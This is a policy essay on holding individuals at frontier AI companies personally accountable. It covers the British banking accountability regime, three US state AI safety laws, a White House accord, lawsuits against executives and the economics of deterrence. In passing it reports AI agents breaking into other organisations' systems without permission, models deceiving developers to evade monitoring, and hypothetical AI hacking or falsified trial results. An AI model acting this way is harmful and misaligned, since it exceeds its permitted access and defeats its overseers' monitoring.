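# Holding individuals at AI companies personally accountable: design options and precedents

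## Who answers when an AI company causes harm

An individual accountability regime is a set of rules that makes named people inside a company answer personally, to a regulator or a court, for decisions they are responsible for. They might include the executive who approved a product or the manager who ran the department that should have tested it. The company remains liable as well. British banks have worked under the best-known regime of this kind since 2016, and some similar rules exist for medicines, company accounts and workplace safety.

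Some campaigners and lawmakers now want to extend personal accountability to people at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three US states have passed laws for these companies, covering risks of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The laws penalize only the company, with a maximum of three million dollars per violation.

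A full regime has six parts, and a legislature can adopt some without the others. The first is naming, which requires a document, known as a responsibilities map, that records which person answers for which part of the company's work. Without one, an executive under investigation can say, often truthfully, that a colleague or a committee was responsible. The second is vetting. A regulator may have to approve people before they take the top posts, while the company itself regularly confirms that employees in risky jobs further down are fit for their roles (staff certification). The third is signing, in which an executive signs a statement that certain facts are true or that the company followed certain rules. Statutes often call this "certification" too, but it is an attestation about the content of the statement and not about an employee's fitness. The fourth is disclosure rules, which oblige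 individual staff to tell the regulator what they know, or protect them when they do.

The last two parts, the fault standard and the penalty, determine how much the others matter. The fault standard sets how badly a person must have behaved to be held liable. At one end, a prosecutor has to prove that the person knew of the violation. Under the British test, in the middle, a manager is liable for failing to take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in that job to prevent the breach. At the other end, the American responsible corporate officer doctrine allows a court to convict an officer who had the power to prevent certain violations, even one who never knew of them. Penalties range from fines and the clawback of pay already received to industry bans and prison. Their effect depends on indemnification, a company's promise to cover its staff's legal costs, damages or fines.

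### The British model

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) came out of the 2008 financial crisis and the LIBOR scandal that followed. Traders at several banks had rigged LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate on which a vast number of loans and contracts depended, and in 2012 Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards. In its final report, in 2013, the commission complained that hardly anyone senior could be held responsible for the failures. Top bankers said that they had not known, or that the decision had been collective. *Individual Accountability in Financial Services*, by Salem and Roche, quotes the commission's verdict that too many bankers had worked in "an environment with insufficient personal responsibility".

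Before the SMCR, British regulators approved individuals in banks under the "approved persons regime". The SMCR limited that approval to the most senior people, who form its top tier, and made each of them responsible for specific matters. These senior managers need approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority or both. Each has a statement of responsibilities, which the bank must reconcile with a responsibilities map of its whole management. The regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities, such as the firm's business model and its defences against financial crime, and the bank must assign each one to a senior manager so that nobody can argue it was everyone's job. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulators can penalise a senior manager who was responsible at the time for the activity in which the breach occurred and who did not take the steps one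 could reasonably expect of a person in that position to avoid it.

The middle tier covers people such as traders and sales staff, who hold no senior post but could do significant harm to the firm or its clients. The firm must identify these people and certify that they are fit and proper for their roles. Regulators used to approve them, so the change makes the firm responsible for bad appointments. The bottom tier consists of conduct rules for almost all staff, with exceptions for roles such as security guards. The rules are broad, requiring staff to act with integrity, skill, care and diligence. Firms must train staff in the rules, report disciplinary action to the regulators, and give fuller references to the next employer. These references make it harder for someone with a bad record to start afresh at another bank.

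The regime has applied to banks since March 2016, to insurers since December 2018 and to almost all other regulated financial firms in the UK since December 2019. Regulators in Hong Kong, Australia, Singapore and Ireland have adopted versions of it. In the United States, brokers must register certain staff and managers with an industry body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, but neither that body nor the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prescribes a list of responsibilities for firms to assign. Salem and Roche suggest treating the US as the control group when studying the UK regime.

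### The decisions that matter at a frontier developer

A regime for AI would need its own list of responsibilities. The earliest decision is whether to start a training run, which commits a great deal of computing power to a model whose abilities nobody can fully predict. Next come the risk tests: which dangerous abilities to look for, how hard to look, and what result should stop the project. The company also decides when its own staff may start using the model. This decision matters more than it once seemed to. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that models can cross dangerous capability thresholds while only the developer is using them. Release is the most visible decision, and covers who gets access and with what safeguards. Security matters at every stage, because anyone who copies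 a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the model.

California lawmakers arrived at much the same list. Under the state's SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, its written policy on severe risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, sets out what the framework must describe: the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the measures that follow when a model reaches one, the review before release or extensive internal use, the protection of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and the response to serious incidents. The list has no separate entry for the decision to begin training. The framework must also describe "internal governance practices", but the company chooses what those are and doesn't have to name anyone.

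Company policy therefore largely determines who makes the decisions. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework gave the final decision on release to its chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, after advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic's policy of the same year gave the final judgment on whether safeguards were sufficient to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Below them, the researchers who design the tests and the engineers who control access to the weights do much of the substantive work. An executive who approves a release because of a clean test report relies on people whom few outsiders could name. A developer may also change these arrangements as it likes, but if the change materially modifies its framework, SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

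### What the state laws require, and of whom

California acted first when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois became the third state in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this act as the first to require a yearly audit by an independent third party.

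All three laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer trains such models and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to the large developers. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents. Examples include a theft of weights that leads to death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The laws also forbid materially false statements about these risks. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report dangers, but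 the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Party that pays the main penalties | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
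| Cap on those penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek them | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

California's legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York lowered its two caps from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. For any company large enough to face these penalties, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. An attorney general could allege several violations at once, and a public lawsuit hurts a company more than the fine does. Even so, the money alone seems unlikely to change a release decision at a company with billions in sales.

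Under the three laws, a large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a forbidden false statement, or not complying with its own framework. It can't be penalized for having a weak framework, as long as it follows it, because none of the laws sets a standard of adequacy. The lack of such a standard is Americans for Responsible Innovation's main complaint about the state laws.

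These penalty clauses don't mention executives or employees. The word "person" in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* technically includes an individual, so someone who personally trained a frontier model and had half a billion dollars in revenue would count as a large developer, but an employee of a large developer would not. None of the three statutes provides for prison sentences for staff, though some legislators have drafted bills that would.

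The statutes come close to naming responsible people in two places. New York requires each large developer to file a disclosure statement naming three contacts with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The contacts receive inquiries but are not responsible for safety, and the company pays the penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing statement. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes slightly further by requiring the auditor to assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for putting the rules into practice. The auditor could therefore criticise a company for leaving nobody in charge, but the text sets no consequences for the person who is in charge. Americans for Responsible Innovation propose a federal rule that would directly require each developer to name an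 officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its framework.

The three laws give private citizens little power to sue. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits over violations. California's law has no express bar, according to a comparison of the statutes by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but it too allows only the state's attorney general to seek civil penalties. The only private plaintiffs it clearly allows are covered employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger, and they can also recover legal fees.

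### The White House accord

The closest thing to a common rule at the federal level is a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA.

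The two-page text describes four layers of control. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An external auditor or evaluator checks the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The clause on hacking followed recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the most instructive about personal responsibility.

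The accord creates no new regulatory requirement and carries no penalty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other". The accord's text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Like the SMCR, the accord provides for checking, but it gives none of the six people who signed it a personal duty that a regulator could enforce, and its top layer is a committee. The British commission had complained about this sort of collective responsibility in 2013. A board committee with real independence could still be useful, since it would at least put bad news in front of directors, who could not then deny having heard it.

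### Routes that already lead to individuals

Executives at AI companies can already be sued personally. Under ordinary American tort law, an officer can be liable for a wrong that he or she personally directed or took part in, but not merely for holding office. Plaintiffs' lawyers draft their complaints to fit this rule. In a complaint over a subscriber Jacob Irwin's use of ChatGPT, Tech Justice Law (2025), a legal advocacy group, alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, directed the product's design, development and safety policies. The Florida Attorney General uses nearly the same words in the state's complaint and adds "personally". For a court to hold Altman liable, plaintiffs will have to prove that allegation with evidence of particular decisions. A responsibilities map would supply part of that evidence in advance.

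Many such cases are under way, most of them in California. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman whose plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for mental health crises and suicides (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). Altman was among the defendants who supported coordination, and two of the plaintiffs opposed it (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The cases are still at an early stage; by August the judge then in charge had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers. New complaints target a wider group of people. Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026) names Altman, ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors, using placeholders so that the plaintiff can add real names later.

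The rulings of 2026 have kept Altman in these disputes without deciding whether he is personally liable. In April the federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a suit on behalf of the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. OpenAI, Altman and the other defendants had argued that the family was already suing them in state court on behalf of the mother's estate. Seeborg rejected that argument, which did not concern any individual's role. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, claiming that the company had concealed serious risks from users, and is asking the court to hold Altman personally liable. In September a federal judge sent that case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The ruling was about which court should hear the claims, and Altman was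 still a defendant at that point.

A court can dismiss the claims against a company's leaders and still let the claim against the company proceed. In February 2025 another federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, did this in a trademark suit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Face ‘Open AI’ Trademark Owner’s Infringement Claims* (2025). Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI and Altman reached a jury, which rejected it in May 2026. That suit shows that a chief executive can face a jury without any special liability regime. Neither case involved a physical injury, so they are weak guides to the ChatGPT suits.

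A 2025 California law, AB 316, helps plaintiffs by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove fault and causation against each defendant. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) lists AB 316 among the bills that Newsom signed alongside SB 53. Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer can still argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm.

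Securities fraud is a second route. American law forbids anyone to deceive investors about a material fact, whether the company is listed or a private one that sells shares. The SEC often charges individuals. In the year to September 2018, 72 per cent of its enforcement actions included charges against at least one individual, according to Salem and Roche, although insider trading cases inflate the figure. The state laws may make this route more important for AI, because the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers have to publish are also statements investors could rely on. But the law protects investors, so a lie about safety counts only if it mattered to them, and an executive who takes a reckless risk but fully discloses it has not committed securities fraud.

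The third route is company law. Since the 1990s, courts in Delaware, where OpenAI and many other American companies are incorporated, have recognised that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the business, which includes having some system for bringing serious risks to their attention. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that officers owe a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility. The head of safety at a frontier developer could therefore breach this duty by knowingly ignoring warnings about a model. But the claimant must prove bad faith, which is very difficult, and carelessness is not enough. The claim also belongs to the company, so shareholders sue on its behalf and any damages go to the company. Someone who is injured by a model but owns no shares cannot use this route.

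## Why punish people when the company can already be punished

Economists who study deterrence start from the result that personal penalties look unnecessary if a company has to pay for all the harm its staff cause, whether or not anyone was careless. The company will then want to prevent every accident that would cost more than preventing it, and it can make staff cooperate by dismissing them, withholding their bonuses or suing them. It will also raise its prices to cover the harm it still expects, so customers will buy less of a dangerous product. Courts also don't have to work out who inside the company was to blame.

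Companies also have some advantages over courts in controlling staff. In the research survey *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) notes that outsiders may find it very costly to discover which of many employees caused an accident. The company can often find out, and if it can't, it can still improve its training or hiring. A large company also bears a big loss more easily than an employee. If the company and the employee could both pay in full and bargain cheaply, it would hardly matter which of them the law held liable, because they could shift the cost by contract.

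But the result assumes that the company can pay for the harm and discipline anyone who might cause it. Both assumptions are doubtful at a frontier developer.

### When dismissal is too weak a threat

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, worked out what happens when a company can't discipline its staff severely enough. In their example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm. The chance of one is 4 per cent if an employee is careless and 1 per cent if he is careful, and being careful takes effort worth $2,000 to him. Care cuts the expected harm by $15,000, so it is worth the effort. But the worst the company can do to him after an accident is withhold his wage of about $32,000. A three-point drop in the chance of losing that wage is worth only about $970 to him, so he is careless, and the company, which pays for the accidents, can't get him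 to be careful.

Now the state adds a fine of $100,000, which the company could not have collected itself. The employee has about $133,000 to lose, and three per cent of that is $4,000, so care is worth the effort. The company must pay a higher wage to make up for the risk of the fine, but its cost per unit of output still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents. It falls to $37,000 if the state subtracts the employee's fine from the company's bill, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend. A company can therefore be better off when the state can punish its staff. The state can collect more than an employer because it can jail people who don't pay.

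A larger fine on the company would not have the same effect. The company in the example is already using its strongest threat against its staff, so a larger fine would mostly raise its prices. Polinsky and Shavell allow some exceptions. A company that often escapes detection should pay more than the harm when it is caught, and a larger fine might lead a company to supervise its staff more closely, or to pay them more so that they have more to lose. Frontier developers may already have some of this leverage through shares that staff receive only if they stay. But the threat of dismissal won't deter an engineer whom a rival would quickly hire.

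### How large a penalty has to be

The same reasoning gives a simple condition. A penalty deters someone who weighs only gains and losses if

p × s > g

where p is the chance that misconduct leads to a sanction, s is the size of the sanction to that person, and g is what the person gains from the misconduct. Strictly, p is the *extra* chance of punishment that comes from misbehaving. In the example above it is three percentage points and not four, because a careful employee sometimes has an accident too. If a regulator punishes careful people almost as often as careless ones, even a severe penalty gives little reason to be careful.

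This paragraph and the next use an invented example. A founder who owns a tenth of a company gains $200 million by skipping some safety tests and launching a model before a rival. If p is 0.5, only a loss above $400 million will deter him. Because he bears a tenth of whatever the company pays, a fine on the company would have to exceed $4 billion to cause him that loss through his shares. The state laws' top penalty of $3 million would cost him $300,000.

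An engineer at the same company has $5 million in equity and would gain $500,000 from the early launch. At the same p, a loss of just over $1 million is enough to deter her. A penalty of $400 million would ruin her. If she thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that a court will wrongly blame her, her expected loss exceeds the $500,000 she would gain, and she will refuse to approve even a safe release. Polinsky and Shavell warn that when courts make mistakes, staff may take excessive care or avoid useful work altogether, especially if they dislike risk. A flat penalty large enough to deter founders is therefore too large for engineers.

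Their remedy is to use different rules for the company and its staff. The company should pay for all the harm regardless of fault, while an employee should be punished only for falling below a standard of care. Employees then have a strong incentive to meet the standard, because those who do will be punished only through legal error. Prison also becomes a more practical threat, since the state hardly ever has to carry it out if nearly everyone complies. But a court must be able to tell how careful the person was, which is easier for a bus driver than for someone who decides how many weeks to spend testing a new AI model, because the profession has no settled standard for such testing.

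### Founders, former staff and gatekeepers

Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company wants its employees to be careful, but there may be nobody who can insist that the people at the top are careful. According to Kraakman's survey, the legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and William Carney, who studied securities fraud, argued that company liability may do little to deter senior managers who act for their own benefit, particularly when the company is close to bankruptcy and they have little left to lose. A founder may also be too popular or too useful to remove. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

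An employer can't dismiss someone who has already left. A researcher who cuts a corner in an evaluation may be working for a rival by the time the harm appears. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish two kinds of defendant that earlier writers had treated as one: the "disappearing defendant", whom the law fails to catch, and the "judgment proof" one, who can't pay. In the condition above, disappearing lowers p, and a lack of money limits s. A public regulator can do more than an employer about disappearing defendants because it can still investigate people after they change jobs, provided that someone recorded who made the decision.

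A smaller penalty may also be enough to deter someone other than the founder. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who could prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor profit most from it. The usual examples are the accountants and lawyers whose approval a fraudulent company needs. At a frontier developer, the gatekeeper might be the head of safety, who must sign off on a release. If she would gain only $1 million from an early launch (another invented figure), a loss of a little over $2 million would deter her at a p of 0.5, compared with the $400 million needed to deter the founder.

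Holding a gatekeeper such as a head of safety accountable only works if she can stop a release. Kraakman notes in a later survey that gatekeeping depends largely on how easily a wrongdoer can get around an honest gatekeeper, and a founder can do so easily if he can replace a reluctant head of safety with a more obliging one. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) therefore asks AI companies to name both the person who can halt a system and the person who answers for deploying it despite a serious warning. It compares this to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station is enough to stop the launch. The drawback is that a gatekeeper bears the blame for a bad release but gets little of the reward for a good one, so it is always safer for her to refuse.

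### Harm larger than the company

Even a company with perfect control over its staff will take too much risk if it can't pay for the harm it might cause. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. Its larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

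To use invented figures, suppose that releasing an AI model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $50 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It will go ahead if the release is worth $20 billion to it, even though the expected harm is more than twice that amount. It will also reject some worthwhile safety measures, such as one that costs $15 billion and halves the risk. That measure would prevent $25 billion of expected harm but save the company only $5 billion.

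Harm on this scale is plausible. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and points out that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus. Friedman adds that competition makes the problem worse, because being first to market may bring an enormous advantage. Each company therefore has a reason to cut corners, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. In this situation the company wants its staff to take the risk, rather than merely failing to control them, and may pay them bonuses for taking it.

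Personal penalties can't fill the gap in compensation, since even a founder with $100 billion could pay for only 2 per cent of the harm in the example. They can still deter, because a penalty only has to exceed what the person gains, but this depends heavily on when the penalty is imposed. Suppose the founder's $100 billion is a tenth of the company's shares. The release brings him $2 billion, and a 1 per cent chance of losing his shares costs him an expected $1 billion, so he favours the release. If the law punishes him only after a catastrophe, the chance of punishment is at most 1 per cent, and the fine would have to exceed $100 billion to change his mind. By then his shares would be worthless and he couldn't pay it. He could still be sent to prison, but the chance of that would be small when he decides on the release.

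A regulator could instead punish the conduct that creates the risk, such as skipping a required test or hiding a warning. Such breaches happen far more often than catastrophes, and a regulator can find them while the founder still has the money to pay a penalty. If the chance of punishment for the breach were 0.5, a penalty above $2 billion would deter him. Under the British banking regime, the regulator can likewise act before a bank collapses.

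Rules for companies can also address the gap. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) examines rules that let only companies with enough money or insurance carry on a dangerous activity. These rules can improve decisions about risk but may shut out smaller companies whose work is worthwhile, and no AI developer could set aside $5 trillion. Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one can't, in proportion to how risky each of them is. This would give the companies a reason to watch one another, and the industry has more money than any single company. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes liability without fault for developers of the most autonomous, general and intelligent systems, and would shield those who build more limited ones.

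The Future of Life Institute's model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, also imposes liability without fault, and it may apply to individuals. Its definition of a frontier developer includes any person who controls one through "day-to-day managerial authority" over the development, training, evaluation or release of models. It excludes passive investors, and board members without such authority. A chief executive who runs these activities could therefore owe damages for a catastrophe no matter how careful they had been. On Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, this is the wrong rule for an individual because it gives a weaker incentive to take care than a rule that exempts careful people from liability.

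### The public case for personal liability

The best-known advocates of personal liability make a simpler argument about what executives have at stake. Giorgos Tsetis is an investor in Anthropic and xAI who previously led Nutrafol, a company that sells hair-growth supplements. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) writes that he was legally responsible if the supplements hurt anyone, and that this kept him awake at night, which he considers a good thing. A safety checklist covers what to test, but personal liability makes executives worry about what the list leaves out. They make sure bad news reaches them early and become more willing to delay a product. Tsetis also thinks liability helped his business by earning customers' trust.

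Tsetis's main complaint about the present system is that AI executives can make billions from a decision while risking nothing personally, and that a corporate fine is "just another line item". In the condition above, g is very large and s is close to zero. He slightly overstates how little executives risk, given the pending lawsuits against Altman.

He wants to punish only leaders who release systems they know to be seriously dangerous, badly underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. This limit would protect the careful engineer in the earlier example. But it complicates his claim about bad news, because if executives are liable only for what they know, some will prefer not to hear it. His evidence is his own experience at one company, though the fact that he invests in AI companies and still wants the rule makes his case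 somewhat stronger.

Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, argues in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (2026) that criminal liability is the simplest way to regulate AI, and that existing laws would largely suffice if prosecutors were willing to use them. He would prefer sensible regulation but doesn't trust the Trump administration to provide it, so he looks to state prosecutors and civil suits. He sets aside human extinction and considers more ordinary disasters, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic controls and causing fatal crashes, or falsifying the results of a drug trial. Baker thinks such disasters would become less likely if Altman, Amodei and Musk knew that they might spend years in prison.

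Baker's comparison with drunk driving is better than it first looks. The police arrest drunk drivers who haven't hit anyone, which makes punishment much more likely than if they waited for a crash. Baker says in an earlier version of the essay, *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, that companies should likewise face possible criminal penalties for testing models without appropriate safeguards. But the state AI laws set no measurable limit like the blood alcohol limit for drivers, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a developer's safeguards were bad enough to be criminal.

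### The case for punishing only the company

Many harmful decisions at a large company aren't made by any one person. One team chooses the tests, another builds the environment the model runs in, and an executive approves a summary of their work. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that thousands of people may contribute to such a system without any one of them intending or foreseeing the harm. It suggests holding the developer liable as a group, without having to find any individual at fault. If prosecutors must still find a culprit, they may choose whoever left the clearest paper trail. The company can then blame that person without changing the process that led to the harm.

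Personal liability can also make managers too cautious. According to Kraakman's survey, the legal scholar Bruce Chapman argues that managers who fear for themselves will spend the company's money on reducing their own risk, well beyond what safety justifies. An AI developer might, for example, withhold a useful medical model because no manager wants to be personally liable for approving its release. Putting the liability on the company avoids this problem.

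The most developed proposal of this kind for AI is a new criminal offence, set out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026). It is meant to fill a gap in existing law. What OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would have been a series of crimes if a person had done it. But American and English law generally convict a company through a person who acted with a guilty mind, and an AI system is neither an employee nor a manager. Slabe's offence would not require such a person. The prosecution would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system, and that the system caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Deployment would include internal use. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

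Slabe adapted this structure from a 2023 British offence. Under that offence, a large organisation is guilty if an associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organisation proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. The burden of proof is on the company because it has the evidence. Slabe rejects criminal liability without a defence, since convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is supposed to express. He also thinks a conviction can achieve things that damages can't, because a court could withdraw a model, or put the company on probation and make it run a supervised safety programme.

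The defence also addresses a weakness of company liability. Arlen pointed out that strict liability can discourage a company from investigating itself, because it may uncover the evidence that convicts it. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms, such as the conviction that helped to destroy the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, might discourage them from monitoring for misconduct. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) favours regimes that give companies credit for monitoring in such cases. Under Slabe's offence, a developer that had monitored its models closely could use that monitoring as evidence in its defence.

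Even so, the offence would not remove the main reasons for personal penalties. A court still could not take more from a company than the company is worth. The offence also requires actual harm, so its effect on rare catastrophes depends on a threshold low enough to cover the smaller incidents that come before them. A conviction would hurt founders' shareholdings and reputations, but it might have little effect on an executive who had sold their shares and left. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes mainly to change how companies behave. He also does not treat company and personal liability as alternatives. As a policy adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that expose employers to fines of tens of millions and their officers to up to 25 years in prison.

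## Naming who is responsible for which decision

Before a regulator or court can judge how an executive handled a decision, it has to establish that the decision was theirs. This is slow after an accident, when everyone has a reason to understate their own part. The British regime requires banks to document in advance who is responsible for which decisions, and to keep those documents up to date.

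### How a British bank divides responsibility

The SMCR divides a bank's work in three overlapping ways, so if one misses a matter, another should cover it. It starts with a list of senior posts, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of compliance. Anyone who holds one of these posts is responsible for its core work, whatever else the bank assigns them. *SUP 10C.11 Statements of responsibilities*, a section of the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, describes this inherent responsibility as "in many ways" the most important one a senior manager has.

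The FCA's table lists 21 prescribed responsibilities, though some apply only to certain kinds of firm, and the Prudential Regulation Authority has its own list. Several protect the people who check everyone else's work. For example, a senior manager must safeguard the independence of the compliance department, and many firms must have a "whistleblowers' champion". Under the FCA's *SYSC 24.3 Who prescribed responsibilities should be allocated to*, these protective responsibilities normally go to non-executive directors, who don't run any part of the business and so have less reason to want weak checks.

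The same guidance limits how a firm can assign responsibilities. An executive who holds a prescribed responsibility should generally be the most senior person managing that area, with enough resources and authority to do the job. Nobody should have so many responsibilities that they can't carry them out. A firm may split a responsibility into parts if it can justify the split, but generally between no more than two managers. It needs a particular reason, such as a job share or a handover, to make two people jointly responsible for the whole.

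Finally, the FCA has a catch-all requirement. Its *SYSC 26.2 Purpose* explains that a senior manager must be accountable for every area of a firm's activities, including any that the regulators didn't think to list. To help firms find gaps, the FCA gives 33 examples of business areas, from mortgage advice to information technology and the legal department. An AI regulator would need a catch-all even more than a banking regulator does. In 2022, for example, hardly anyone would have listed supervising AI agents as a function that needed a senior manager.

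The bank writes the result into a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, a single self-contained document. The FCA can ask for a tailored entry, for example to make one named manager responsible for repairing a fault found in an inspection. The bank must revise the statement immediately when the manager's job changes significantly. It used to have to send the regulator each revised version, but the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) lets it send them together once every six months and leave out any change it reverses within that period. A frontier developer may release several models in six months, so its regulator would probably want updates sooner.

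The responsibilities map shows the whole structure in one place. Banks, most insurers and the largest other firms must have one. The FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime* requires the map to show reporting lines, the names and responsibilities of directors and senior managers, the matters reserved for the board, and the firm's reasons for letting people share a prescribed responsibility. A small, simple firm's map may fit on one sheet of paper, while a large bank's can be an electronic folder with an index. Investigators need old versions to find out who was in charge on the day of a decision. The FCA tells firms to treat these versions as important records, and many insurers must keep each one for ten years.

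Responsibilities also have to be handed over when staff change. When a senior manager starts a job, the bank must take all reasonable steps to give them the information they could reasonably expect to need. The FCA wants this to include possible rule breaches, regulators' unresolved concerns, and the predecessor's opinions as well as facts and figures. A manager who suddenly falls ill can't write a good handover note. According to TISA's *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will (December 2019)* (2019), a note from a trade body, the most common solution is for managers to keep a "living will", a running record of current problems and how they dealt with earlier ones.

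### Other countries' versions

The foreign versions of the SMCR differ mainly on which people they cover and on whether firms have to obey them.

| Regime | Firms in scope | Non-executive directors in scope | How firms allocate responsibilities | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: SMCR | Almost all regulated financial firms | Some, such as committee chairs | Mandatory list, plus a catch-all for larger firms | Binding |
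| Australia: Financial Accountability Regime | Banks, insurers, pension funds | All | Mandatory list | Binding |
| Ireland: Senior Executive Accountability Regime | About 150 banks, insurers and investment firms | All | Mandatory list, plus a catch-all | Binding |
| Hong Kong: Manager-in-Charge rules | Securities firms | None | A manager for each of eight core functions | Binding |
| Singapore: accountability guidelines | Financial firms with 50 or more staff | None | Firm identifies the managers of its core functions | Guidance |

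Australia's regime replaced a narrower one for banks. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Australia and Ireland both cover every director, while Britain covers only directors in particular posts. PA Consulting's *Individual Accountability Regimes*, a comparison that the Swiss government commissioned after the Credit Suisse crisis, reports an executive's complaint that under the British rule, directors who have served for years suddenly need approval when they become chair of a committee.

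The Irish list of prescribed responsibilities is longer than the British one. *Banking on cultural change* (2023), an article about the Irish regime, points out an entry that the British list lacks: a named person must ensure that the firm prevents further harm once it learns it has harmed its customers. A law on AI could include a similar duty for models that turn out to be dangerous after release.

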